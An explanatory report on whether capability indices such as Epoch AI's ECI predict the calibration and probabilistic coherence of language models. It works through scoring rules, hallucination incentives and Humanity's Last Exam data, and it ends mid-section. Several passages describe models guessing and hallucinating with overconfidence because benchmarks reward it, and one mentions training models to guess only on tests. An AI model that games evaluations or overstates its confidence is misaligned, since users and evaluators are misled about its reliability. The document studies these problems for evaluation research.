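# Does general capability predict calibration and coherence in language models?

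## What capability indices, calibration and coherence measure

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training, which often includes reinforcement learning. Evaluators compare models mainly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks scored from 0 to 100%. A benchmark stops being informative once most models pass it, so several organisations now publish capability indices, which combine a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Calibration and coherence concern the probabilities a model attaches to its answers. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the claims it gives an 80% probability prove true about 80% of the time. It is coherent if its probabilities for related claims are consistent with each other.

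Capability scores are much easier to find than calibration figures. The research organisation Epoch AI ranked 198 models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in June 2026, according to ProPakistani. A position paper, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), argues that practical methods for measuring calibration already exist but that mainstream language research often overlooks them. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of small models with public weights, adds that evaluators rarely report calibration and sensitivity to wording for the same models on the same examples. People choosing a model therefore tend to know its capability score and guess at its calibration and coherence. If the score predicted both, it would be a reasonable basis for that guess. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on how each number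 is produced.

### From benchmark results to one score

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind ECI. They started from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Most of its cells are empty, because nobody runs every model on every test: 179 models and 38 benchmarks yielded 1,324 scores, fewer than one cell in five. The method fills the gaps with a simple assumption about how a score arises:

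$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and the slope $\alpha_b$ sets how fast scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

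The fit begins with every capability and difficulty at zero and every slope at one. A least-squares routine then adjusts them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the observed ones, with a small penalty on extreme values. The routine infers difficulty from the scores alone, by comparing how the same models do on different benchmarks. A benchmark comes out as hard if models that do well elsewhere fail on it, and a model that does well on such a benchmark comes out as capable. The equation does not fix the scale's zero point or unit, so Ho and colleagues set both using WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning.

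The published index now uses a Bayesian version of the same equation, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* requires a model to have at least four benchmark scores between 0.1 and 0.9, and puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on the scale. In its example of slope, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty of 145.4, but a model needs about 35 ECI points to climb from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

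ECI values are meaningful only when compared between models, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges. Benchmark scores make the differences easier to interpret. In an earlier edition of Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort solved 87% of a mock mathematics olympiad qualifier and 25% of FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. GPT-4, whose ECI was about 24 points lower, solved 92% of a set of school-level word problems and 1% of the olympiad qualifier.

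One number cannot capture all of a model's capabilities, and Ho and colleagues say that their central assumption is false as a description of the models. The prediction errors show patterns by developer. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. ECI is calculated from how often models succeed, without using how confident they were, so any link between ECI and calibration would not simply be built into the index.

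The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index averages results on a fixed set of tests, ten in the version that *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes. They include GDPval-AA (work tasks), Terminal-Bench Hard (coding) and Tau2-bench Telecom (customer service with software tools) (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The publisher of such an average chooses the tests and their weights, whereas ECI estimates difficulty from the data. Artificial Analysis also runs AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of knowledge and hallucination. An index that included such a test would already measure a little of the reliability that people might want it to predict.

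Researchers with a full table of scores often use the first principal component instead. They put every benchmark on a common scale and find the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models. Benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together get large weights, and a benchmark that correlates weakly with the rest gets a small one. This method does not account for difficulty, and it needs a separate step to fill in missing scores. Because the two indices are built so differently, they may rank the same models differently.

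### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if, among all the answers to which it gives probability $p$, a share $p$ is correct. With real data hardly any two answers carry exactly the same probability, so evaluators sort answers into bins by confidence (0.8 to 0.9, 0.9 to 1.0 and so on) and compare averages within each bin. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

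$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(k)-\text{conf}(k)\big|$$

Bin $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $N$ answers, $\text{acc}(k)$ is the share of the bin's answers that are correct, and $\text{conf}(k)$ is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.9 on each of 100 questions and gets 70 right. All the answers fall into one bin, so the ECE is $|0.70-0.90|=0.20$.

The weakness of ECE is that errors inside a bin can cancel. Suppose the same model gives a confidence of 0.7 on all 100 questions, and answers all 50 easy ones correctly but only 20 of the 50 hard ones. Its accuracy is 70%, so its ECE is zero, but its confidence has no discrimination, meaning it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. ECE also depends on the number of bins and tends to change with accuracy.

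The Brier score avoids the bins. It takes the squared difference between each probability $s_i$ and the outcome $c_i$ (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not) and averages:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i-c_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The model that gives 0.9 on every question scores $0.70\times 0.01+0.30\times 0.81=0.25$. If it gave 0.7 instead, it would score 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the 0.20 gap and is due to miscalibration. The remaining 0.21 comes from giving every question the same probability, and only better discrimination or higher accuracy can lower it. A model can therefore improve its Brier score by getting more answers right without becoming better calibrated, which makes the score misleading for comparing the calibration of weak and strong models. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the counterpart for numerical forecasts,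 and it integrates the Brier score over every threshold.

Both formulas take the confidence $s_i$ as given, but a language model does not store it in any single place. Evaluators obtain it in three main ways. They can use the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or put the same question many times and use the share of samples that agree. With the last method, seven identical answers out of ten count as a confidence of 0.7. Many providers of closed models do not release word-level probabilities, so most comparisons across developers have to use one of the other two methods. Figures obtained by different methods are not interchangeable.

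A second choice concerns what the confidence is compared with. Most assistants pick their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish response calibration, which compares confidence with the correctness of one sampled answer, from capability calibration, which compares it with the model's expected accuracy on that question over many samples. If $\mu_i$ is the expected accuracy on question $i$, the capability version of the Brier score averages $(s_i-\mu_i)^2$. Yang and colleagues prove that the two versions differ by exactly the variance of correctness:

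$$\text{Brier}_{\text{capability}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Brier}_{\text{response}}\big]-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mu_i(1-\mu_i)$$

The last term can substantially affect a model's score. Suppose two models are both right 70% of the time. Model A always solves 70 of 100 problems and never solves the other 30, while Model B solves each of the 100 problems on seven attempts out of ten. Suppose also that each model's stated confidence equals its true success rate on each problem, so A gives 1 or 0 and B always gives 0.7. Both then score 0 on capability calibration, which is perfect. On response calibration A still scores 0, but B scores 0.21, only because its answers vary.

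Yang and colleagues tested how much the choice of target matters in practice, using Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 500 mathematics problems. They gave one predictor perfect information about whether a single sampled answer was right, and used it to estimate the chance that at least one of 64 attempts would succeed. Its mean squared error was 0.154, compared with 0.0005 for a predictor given the true success rates. A comparison of calibration across models should state whether its target was the correctness of a single answer or the success rate, since a more capable model may well also be less variable.

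### Coherence

Probabilistic coherence is agreement among a model's own probabilities. Evaluators can test it without knowing any correct answers, because the rules of probability fix how the numbers must relate. Three rules do most of the work:

$$P(A)+P(\text{not }A)=1$$
$$P(A\text{ and }B)\le P(A)$$
$$P(A)=P(A\mid B)\,P(B)+P(A\mid \text{not }B)\,P(\text{not }B)$$

The first is complementarity, which requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to sum to 1. A model breaks it by giving 0.7 to "the river will flood this spring" and 0.6 to "the river will not flood this spring", which sum to 1.3. The second is the conjunction rule, which a model breaks by giving 0.20 to a flood but 0.30 to a flood together with heavy rain. The third is the law of total probability. If a model gives heavy rain a probability of 0.5, a flood after heavy rain 0.4, and a flood without heavy rain 0.1,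 those answers imply a probability of $0.4\times0.5+0.1\times0.5=0.25$ for a flood. If it answers 0.40 when asked directly, that differs from the implied value by 0.15.

Anyone who acts on such incoherent probabilities can lose money. A person who accepted 0.7 and 0.6 as fair prices for two bets, one paying 1 if the river floods and the other paying 1 if it doesn't, would pay 1.30 for a certain return of 1. Incoherence also makes the probabilities less accurate. Replacing 0.7 and 0.6 with 0.55 and 0.45, which sum to one, lowers the total squared error over the two statements by 0.045 whether or not the river floods.

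Coherence is nonetheless a different property from calibration. A program could answer questions with three possible labels by giving 1/3 to each label and 2/3 to each complement, whatever the item. Its answers would satisfy every identity but contain no information about the item. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) used 60 medical research questions with three possible labels, each correct for 20 questions, so the program would also be perfectly calibrated on that sample.

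A model can also be calibrated but incoherent. For example, suppose half of a set of claims are true. If the model always gives 0.5 when asked whether a claim is true, those answers are calibrated. If it gives 1 for every false claim and 0 for every true one when asked whether a claim is false, those answers are calibrated too. But the two probabilities for each claim should sum to 1, and they sum to 0.5 for true claims and 1.5 for false ones. An evaluator who asked only one form of the question would miss this incoherence.

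Li and colleagues also show how much a coherence score depends on the method used to obtain probabilities. They tested Qwen3.8-27B, another open-weight model, on 480 pairs of a statement and its negation. When they took the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word, the sums for each pair differed from one by 0.293 on average and were mostly too small. When they asked the model to write out its probabilities, the sums differed from one by 0.122 on average and tended to be too large.

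Differences in confidence and random variation between runs can both distort comparisons between strong and weak models. Answers close to 0 or 1 leave little room for a violation, so a model can look more coherent just because it is more confident. Li and colleagues therefore compared systems on pairs with similar probabilities. Random variation also pushes sums away from one, so they put each question twice to Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, and estimated how large a violation this variation alone would produce. The actual violations were about five times as large.

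### Steady answers and consistent choices

A separate measurement of that noise is self-consistency, which means giving the same answer when someone repeats or rewords a question. (The term also names a technique that takes a majority vote among several samples.) A simple measure is the chance that two runs agree. For a model that answers "yes" seven times in ten and "no" three times, that chance is $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$. Rewording is a harder test than repetition, because an evaluator can switch off most of the randomness and get nearly identical output whenever the same question is repeated. Neither test measures accuracy, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

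Preference coherence applies to choices, not probabilities. A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has a cycle, and no ranking of the three options can reproduce its choices. Three pairwise choices can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a model that chose by coin toss would produce a cycle in 25% of triples. A cycle rate of 5% is well below chance and means that the preferences can nearly be ranked, though they may still not be sensible.

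### Families, generations and tiers

Comparing models across developers mixes together many differences, such as data, size, post-training and default answering style. Comparing models within a family, meaning one developer's named line, removes some of these differences. Within a family, a generation is one of its successive releases, and a tier is a size or price class. OpenAI's GPT-5 line has both generations and tiers, and Epoch AI reports ECI values with 90% intervals for models in this line.

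| Generation | Top tier | Middle tier | Low tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-5: 150.0 (fixed point of the scale) | mini: 145.9 (144.1–147.5) | nano: 141.1 (136.9–143.0) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | GPT-5.4: 156.5 (154.6–158.4) | Mini: 149.3 (147.8–151.0) | Nano: 146.3 (144.2–148.0) |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | Sol: 161.1 (158.7–164.4) | Terra: 158.9 (156.4–161.4) | Luna: 156.2 (153.8–158.6) |

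GPT-5.6 Luna, the low tier of a newer generation, has almost the same ECI score as GPT-5.4, the top tier of an older one. If they differed in calibration, the cause would have to be something that ECI does not measure. Neighbouring tiers of GPT-5.6 have overlapping intervals, so their exact order is less certain than the decimals suggest.

The same model can also have different scores with and without extended reasoning. In the earlier edition of Epoch AI's data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.1 without it and 142.5 with it, a gap nearly as wide as the one between Sol and Luna. A study that measures calibration in one setting therefore needs the capability score from the same setting. Scores also change between editions because Epoch AI refits all models together whenever new results arrive.

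### Reading a correlation across a handful of models

Most studies of the link between capability and reliability report a Spearman correlation. The calculation ranks the models on each measure, takes the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of model $i$, and, when there are no ties, computes

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

for $n$ models. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give -1, and unrelated rankings give values around 0. The sign needs care. Low ECE and low Brier scores are good, so a negative correlation between capability and ECE means that more capable models are better calibrated.

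Samples in this field are small, often between 7 and 28 models, and an estimate of $\rho$ is much less precise with 7 models than with 28. The table uses standard approximations that treat the models as independent draws.

| Number of models | Smallest correlation (either sign) that passes a two-sided 5% test | Rough 95% interval around an observed 0.6 | Correlation if rankings match except that the top model on one comes last on the other |
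|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.79 | -0.3 to 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 14 | 0.54 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.60 |
| 28 | 0.38 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.79 |

With 7 models, an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with no relation, and one odd model can reduce an otherwise perfect correlation to nearly zero. Failing to find a correlation among 7 models is also weak evidence that none exists. With 28 models, the sign of the correlation is fairly reliable, but its strength is still uncertain.

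The choice of models matters as much as their number. Scores in Epoch AI's table range from 54 for a small 2023 chatbot to above 160 for the leading models of 2026. In a sample that spans most of that range, capability will correlate strongly with almost anything that has improved since 2023. A sample of recent leading models may show no correlation, because their scores are within a few points of one another and the uncertainty intervals are wider than those differences. The models also aren't independent. Those from one developer share data and post-training methods, so if one developer builds models that are both capable and state modest confidence, several data points shift together. In the worst case, 28 models from four developers provide little more information than four models would.

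## Reasons to expect a link, and reasons to doubt it

### How training rewards honest probabilities

A language model's training begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Its penalty is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually followed. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster who wants the lowest expected penalty should report the true probability. If an event has true probability $v$ and the forecaster reports $s$, the expected loss is

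$$L(s)=-v\log s-(1-v)\log(1-s)$$

If an event has probability $v$ and a model reports $s$, the derivative of the expected log loss with respect to $s$ is $-v/s+(1-v)/(1-s)$, which is zero only at $s=v$, where the loss is lowest. For an event that happens 70% of the time, the average log loss is 0.61 for a report of 0.7, 0.76 for a report of 0.9 and 0.69 for a report of 0.5. Better language models generally have lower log loss, so one might expect their probabilities to be better calibrated too.

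However, no real model can represent every possible set of probabilities, and the best one it can represent may be miscalibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example using logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve. Two outcomes are equally common. A measurement $x$ is spread evenly between -3 and 1 when the first occurs, and evenly between -1 and 3 when the second does. The true probability of the second outcome is therefore 0 below -1, 0.5 between -1 and 1, and 1 above that. A smooth curve can't follow those steps, and the one with the lowest log loss is severely miscalibrated, even though always answering 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated.

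Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs would lower its expected loss. Suppose a model gives 0.9 on a group of questions and gets 70% of them right. Changing every 0.9 to 0.7 would cut the loss on that group from 0.76 to 0.61. A large neural network could make that change with a few extra layers, so Błasiok and colleagues argue informally that thorough training should already have made it. The improvement also has to hold on new data, which is plausible for language models, since they train on huge datasets. It is less plausible for an earlier generation of image classifiers, which fitted small datasets closely and were poorly calibrated.

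A weak model can meet this condition as well as a strong one, so the theory predicts that well-trained networks will be calibrated whatever their capability. Calibration would be linked to capability only if stronger models came closer to meeting the condition. The theory also applies only to the probabilities a model assigns to words. When an assistant writes "I am 90% sure", pretraining has favored the number a human author would probably have written, which may have little to do with the assistant's own chance of being right.

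### How accuracy limits incoherence

The argument for coherence is simpler. True probabilities obey the rules of probability, so two valid ways of calculating the same one must agree. Let $T$ be the true probability of an event, $d$ the model's direct answer, and $r$ the value implied by its other answers through the law of total probability. By the triangle inequality,

$$|d-r|=|(d-T)+(T-r)|\le|d-T|+|r-T|$$

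The gap between the two values can't exceed the sum of their errors, so a model with no errors is perfectly coherent. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) uses the same inequality on a log-odds scale and points out that part of any correlation between incoherence and error follows automatically from it.

A model might give a flood a probability of 0.40 when asked directly, while its answers about heavy rain imply 0.25. Whatever the true probability is, the errors in these two estimates must total at least 0.15, the gap between the estimates. If the true probability is 0.30, for example, the errors are 0.10 and 0.05, which total exactly 0.15.

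A coherent model can still be inaccurate. Suppose the model's direct answer is still 0.40, but it now gives a flood a probability of 0.6 after heavy rain and 0.2 without it, with heavy rain at 0.5. The implied value is $0.6\times0.5+0.2\times0.5=0.40$, so the gap is zero, but both values are wrong by 0.10. A second model with a direct answer of 0.32 and an implied value of 0.28 is much more accurate but slightly less coherent. Greater accuracy lowers the maximum possible gap, but the actual gap can grow or shrink within that limit.

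Capability indexes pose another difficulty because benchmarks mostly measure whether a model picks the right answer, while the bound concerns errors in its probabilities. A model that gives 0.9 to every true statement and 0.3 to its negation would score 100% on a true-or-false test, even though each pair of probabilities would sum to 1.2 instead of 1.

### How grading rewards guessing

Much of the case against a link starts from the fact that post-training optimises something other than log loss. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known version of this argument. It defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and traces them first to pretraining and then to the way evaluators grade models.

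A birthday that never appears in the training text follows no pattern that a model could learn. The best a pretrained model can do is to spread its probability over 365 dates. Those probabilities are honest, but any date the model then writes will be wrong 364 times in 365. For a simplified world of such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove a bound that, without some small terms, is

$$\text{error rate}\gtrsim(\text{share of training facts that appear exactly once})-\delta$$

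where $\delta$ measures miscalibration. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Calibration here means agreement between the model's distribution of texts and that of its training data. An assistant that has learned to say "I don't know" may be miscalibrated in this sense and still state accurate confidences, so the theorem doesn't show that truthful assistants must misjudge their own accuracy.

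Post-training could teach the model to abstain, but most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing scores higher whenever $p$ is above zero. For example, a model that knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and guesses on the rest, with a 25% chance of getting each right, scores 70 on average, with 30 wrong answers. A model with the same knowledge that abstains on the other 40 scores 60 and makes no errors.

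Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. The expected score of a guess becomes

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ exceeds $t$. At a threshold of 0.5 an error costs one point, and the guessing model falls to 40. At 0.75 an error costs three points, and it falls to -20. The abstaining model scores 60 throughout.

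Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining. A capability index built from such scores ranks a model that guesses when it doesn't know the answer above an equally knowledgeable one that abstains. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini come close to this case. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy but got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

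That comparison comes from the 2026 *Nature* version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which also reports an experiment on four leading models of the time. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This filter reduced errors but also reduced accuracy for all four, in GPT-5's case from 0.49 to 0.42. With one point deducted per error, the filter raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Without the filter, all four models had negative scores when the question stated a penalty of three or nine points per error, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them. These models were highly capable but still strongly overconfident on hard factual questions. However, Kalai and colleagues used default settings and do not present the results as a controlled comparison between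 models.

*Paper close reading*, a blog post on the abstract and introduction of the 2025 paper, raises the objection that leading closed models seem to hallucinate less, which would be surprising if developers were optimising for benchmarks that reward guessing. When its author repeated the paper's question about Kalai's birthday, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 said they didn't know. DeepSeek's default model invented an answer three times, but said it didn't know when the prompt offered that option. The post also suggests that developers could train a model to guess only on tests. A few prompts are weak evidence, but the objection is a good one, because benchmarks can encourage guessing without being the strongest influence on the finished model. The *Nature* article itself accepts that hallucination rates have fallen substantially.

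Other critics think benchmarks get too much of the blame. Wei Xing, in a ScienceAlert article, points to users who want confident answers and to the extra computing needed to assess uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that reinforcement learning from human feedback can reward a confident response whether or not it is correct. If these critics are right, new grading rules alone won't solve the problem. Their disagreement hardly matters for the link with capability, since each of these pressures would also make assistants overconfident.

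*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues more radically that the architecture of these models has no internal state corresponding to ignorance, so they would still hallucinate even if developers rewarded abstention. This looks too strong. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with a reward for "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. Scale may therefore help once training rewards abstention. But OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, says it is a misconception that only larger models can avoid hallucination.

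It is unclear how much of the problem comes from ignorance and how much from incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them empirically. There is some direct evidence that post-training matters. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) found higher ECE in assistants than in their pretrained versions at every size.

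### How calibration error can fall without self-knowledge

Even a strong correlation between capability and low calibration error might mean very little. Consider a model that gives the same confidence $q$ to every answer and has accuracy $a$. As Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show,

$$\text{ECE}=|a-q|$$
$$\text{Brier}=a(1-q)^2+(1-a)q^2=q^2+a(1-2q)$$

A model that assigns 0.9 confidence to every answer has a Brier score of $0.81-0.8a$, where $a$ is its accuracy. If its accuracy rises from 60% to 85%, its ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and its Brier score falls from 0.33 to 0.13, even though it still assigns the same confidence to right and wrong answers. The same study found that adjusting for accuracy often changed which model in a pair was better calibrated.

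A standard decomposition of the Brier score shows where the improvement comes from. Group the answers by stated confidence, so that group $k$ has $n_k$ answers, confidence $s_k$ and accuracy $a_k$. Then

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(s_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is the squared calibration gap, so a low value is good, despite the name. Resolution measures how far accuracy differs between confidence levels, and a high value is good. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. The third model in the table below has 60% accuracy, but its confidence partly tracks which answers are right. It assigns 0.9 confidence to 60 questions and gets 54 of them right, and assigns 0.15 to the other 40 and gets 6 right.

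| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 0.9 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.0900 | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.330 |
| Always says 0.9 | 85% | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.1275 | 0.130 |
| Says 0.9 or 0.15 | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.1350 | 0.2400 | 0.105 |

Going from 60% to 85% accuracy lowers the constant model's Brier score by 0.20. Slightly more than half of that drop comes from the uncertainty term. The rest comes from the reliability term, because accuracy has moved closer to the model's fixed confidence. Resolution stays at zero. The third model has the best Brier score, despite being much less accurate than the second.

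Accuracy affects resolution indirectly by capping it at $a(1-a)$, which is 0.24 at 60% accuracy but only 0.0475 at 95%. A very accurate model makes so few errors that its resolution would be low even if its confidence perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones. Comparing raw resolution would therefore be unfair to strong models, just as comparing raw ECE can be unfair to weak ones.

### What each side predicts

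A negative correlation between a capability index and ECE wouldn't show that capability brings self-knowledge, because higher accuracy alone would also produce it. If capability does bring self-knowledge, models with higher scores should be better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones, less confident when they are wrong, and better calibrated than weaker models at equal accuracy. If the calibration advantage disappears at equal accuracy and the models are no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, capability doesn't bring self-knowledge.

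If accuracy alone explains the link, confidence should barely change as accuracy does. As questions got easier, ECE would fall until accuracy matched the model's usual confidence, then rise. For example, a model that always gives a confidence of 0.9 has an ECE of 0.10 when every answer is correct. Strong models would look overconfident on hard benchmarks and underconfident on easy ones. Evidence that they adjust their confidence to the difficulty of the questions would count against this explanation.

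If the argument from incentives is right, post-training should worsen calibration in models of the same size, and models from developers with different training methods should differ in calibration even when they have the same index score. It would be evidence against the argument if models with equal scores were about equally calibrated regardless of developer.

The bound on incoherence is a theorem, but experiments could refute the assumption that a higher index score means smaller errors in a model's probabilities, and hence smaller inconsistencies between them. Capability is a poor guide to coherence if models at the top of an index violate the rules of probability as badly as models far below them, on the same questions and with the same method of obtaining probabilities.

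## Calibration on factual questions across model families

### The first large comparison

The first large test of whether calibration tracks capability was part of *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which examined how many benchmarks that developers present as measures of AI safety mostly measure general capability. The study covered 27 base models, which have only had pretraining, and 26 chat models, which have also had post-training. Each model's capabilities score was its score on the first principal component of results from twelve benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and reasoning. This component captured 78% of the variation among base models and 71% among chat models.

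Ren and colleagues then computed the Spearman correlation between the chat models' capabilities scores and their scores on each safety benchmark, reversing scales where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They called any correlation below 0.40 low. For comparison, pairs of capability benchmarks correlated at 0.68 on average.

| What the benchmark rewards | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities score |
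|---|---|---|
| Answers that people or graders prefer | MT-Bench; Chatbot Arena | 0.79; 0.62 |
| Knowledge of everyday morality | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Ethical conduct in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | -0.50 |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | -0.67 |
| Absence of social bias | BBQ Ambiguous; BBQ Disambiguated; Winogender; CrowS-Pairs; Discrim-Eval | -0.37; 0.77; 0.76; 0.29; 0.33 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
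| Hard questions for experiments on human oversight | GPQA; QuALITY | 0.78; 0.89 |
| Coping with misleading or altered text | ANLI; AdvGLUE; AdvGLUE++ | 0.82; 0.66; 0.46 |
| Resisting prompts that try to defeat safeguards | Human-written; TAP; GCG | -0.31; -0.43; -0.28 |
| Lacking weapons-related knowledge | WMDP biology; chemistry; cybersecurity | -0.88; -0.81; -0.86 |

You can't reliably tell from a property's name how it correlates with general capability. The two halves of the BBQ bias benchmark had correlations of -0.37 and 0.77, so nobody could have predicted the correlation for calibration.

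Ren and colleagues handled calibration a little differently. They correlated it with accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects and one of their twelve benchmarks, instead of with the capabilities score. They used the Brier score and the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, a relative of ECE that squares the gap in each bin before averaging:

$$\text{RMS calibration error}=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}\big(\text{acc}(k)-\text{conf}(k)\big)^2}$$

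They also ran the same test on 44 image classifiers, using photographs from ImageNet. In the table below, a positive number means that more accurate models scored better.

| Models and test | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Chat models, MMLU | 0.955 | 0.201 |
| Base models, MMLU | 0.986 | 0.025 |
| Image classifiers, ImageNet | 0.985 | 0.152 |

For the same answers, calibration is almost equivalent to accuracy when measured by the Brier score, but has little relation to it when measured by the RMS error. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to the part of the Brier score that falls as accuracy rises, which the RMS error leaves out. Their conclusion that calibration has a relatively low correlation with capability therefore depends on using the RMS error.

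The evidence for "no link" is weak, because with 26 models, an observed correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about -0.2 to 0.55. However, the result held on two other question sets, and the correlation for base models was even closer to zero. Chat models had RMS errors 11.5% higher than base models on average, which fits the earlier evidence that post-training damages calibration.

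These models date from 2024 or earlier, and their confidence was the probability they assigned to each answer option. Users of current assistants see a written answer and, if they ask, a number for how confident the assistant is. The largest collection of results on this stated confidence comes from a much harder test.

### Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. The evaluators ask each model for an answer and a confidence, have another model check the answer against a key, and compute the RMS calibration error in percentage points. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported errors above 70 for every model tested.

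Accuracy and calibration error have both improved a lot since launch, when models with accuracy below 10% had calibration errors above 80. In August 2025, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had 33 models, and the most accurate one answered 25.3% of the questions correctly with a calibration error of 50. By autumn 2026, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard listed 55 models and gave calibration errors for 53 of them. The most accurate model had 54.8% accuracy and an error of 39, and the lowest error for any model was 20.

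Across those 53 models, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and calibration error is -0.86. That looks like strong evidence that more capable models are better calibrated, but it is hard to reconcile with the weak correlation that Ren and colleagues found using the same kind of measure.

A simple bound helps to explain it. The RMS error can't be smaller than the gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy, because averaging first lets errors in opposite directions cancel. For an overconfident model this means

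$$\text{average confidence}\le\text{accuracy}+\text{RMS calibration error}$$

If a model gives the same confidence to every answer, the two sides are equal. The right-hand side is therefore an upper limit on a model's average confidence. The table groups the 53 models by accuracy and gives each group's averages.

| Accuracy on HLE | Models | Average accuracy | Average calibration error | Range of errors | Average ceiling on confidence | Correlation of accuracy and error within the group |
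|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 22 | 6.3 | 79.9 | 69–89 | 86 | -0.38 |
| 10% to 30% | 20 | 18.4 | 60.5 | 34–82 | 79 | -0.62 |
| Above 30% | 11 | 41.2 | 44.5 | 20–57 | 86 | -0.22 |

From the weakest group to the strongest, accuracy rises by 35 points and calibration error falls by 35 points. The same fall would occur if every model put 86% confidence on every answer. The strong models may be less confident than the weak ones, since the ceiling on a model's average confidence can be higher than its actual average. But the published scores can be explained without such a difference, and the simplest reading is that most of the improvement in calibration error came from getting more answers right. Among the 11 strongest models, the correlation is -0.22, too weak to distinguish from zero in such a small group.

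This also suggests a reason the MMLU results look different. The probabilities a model assigns to answer options may follow its real chance of being right more closely than its stated confidence does. The two studies also used different models and questions, so the method of obtaining confidence is only a plausible part of the explanation.

### Models of equal accuracy

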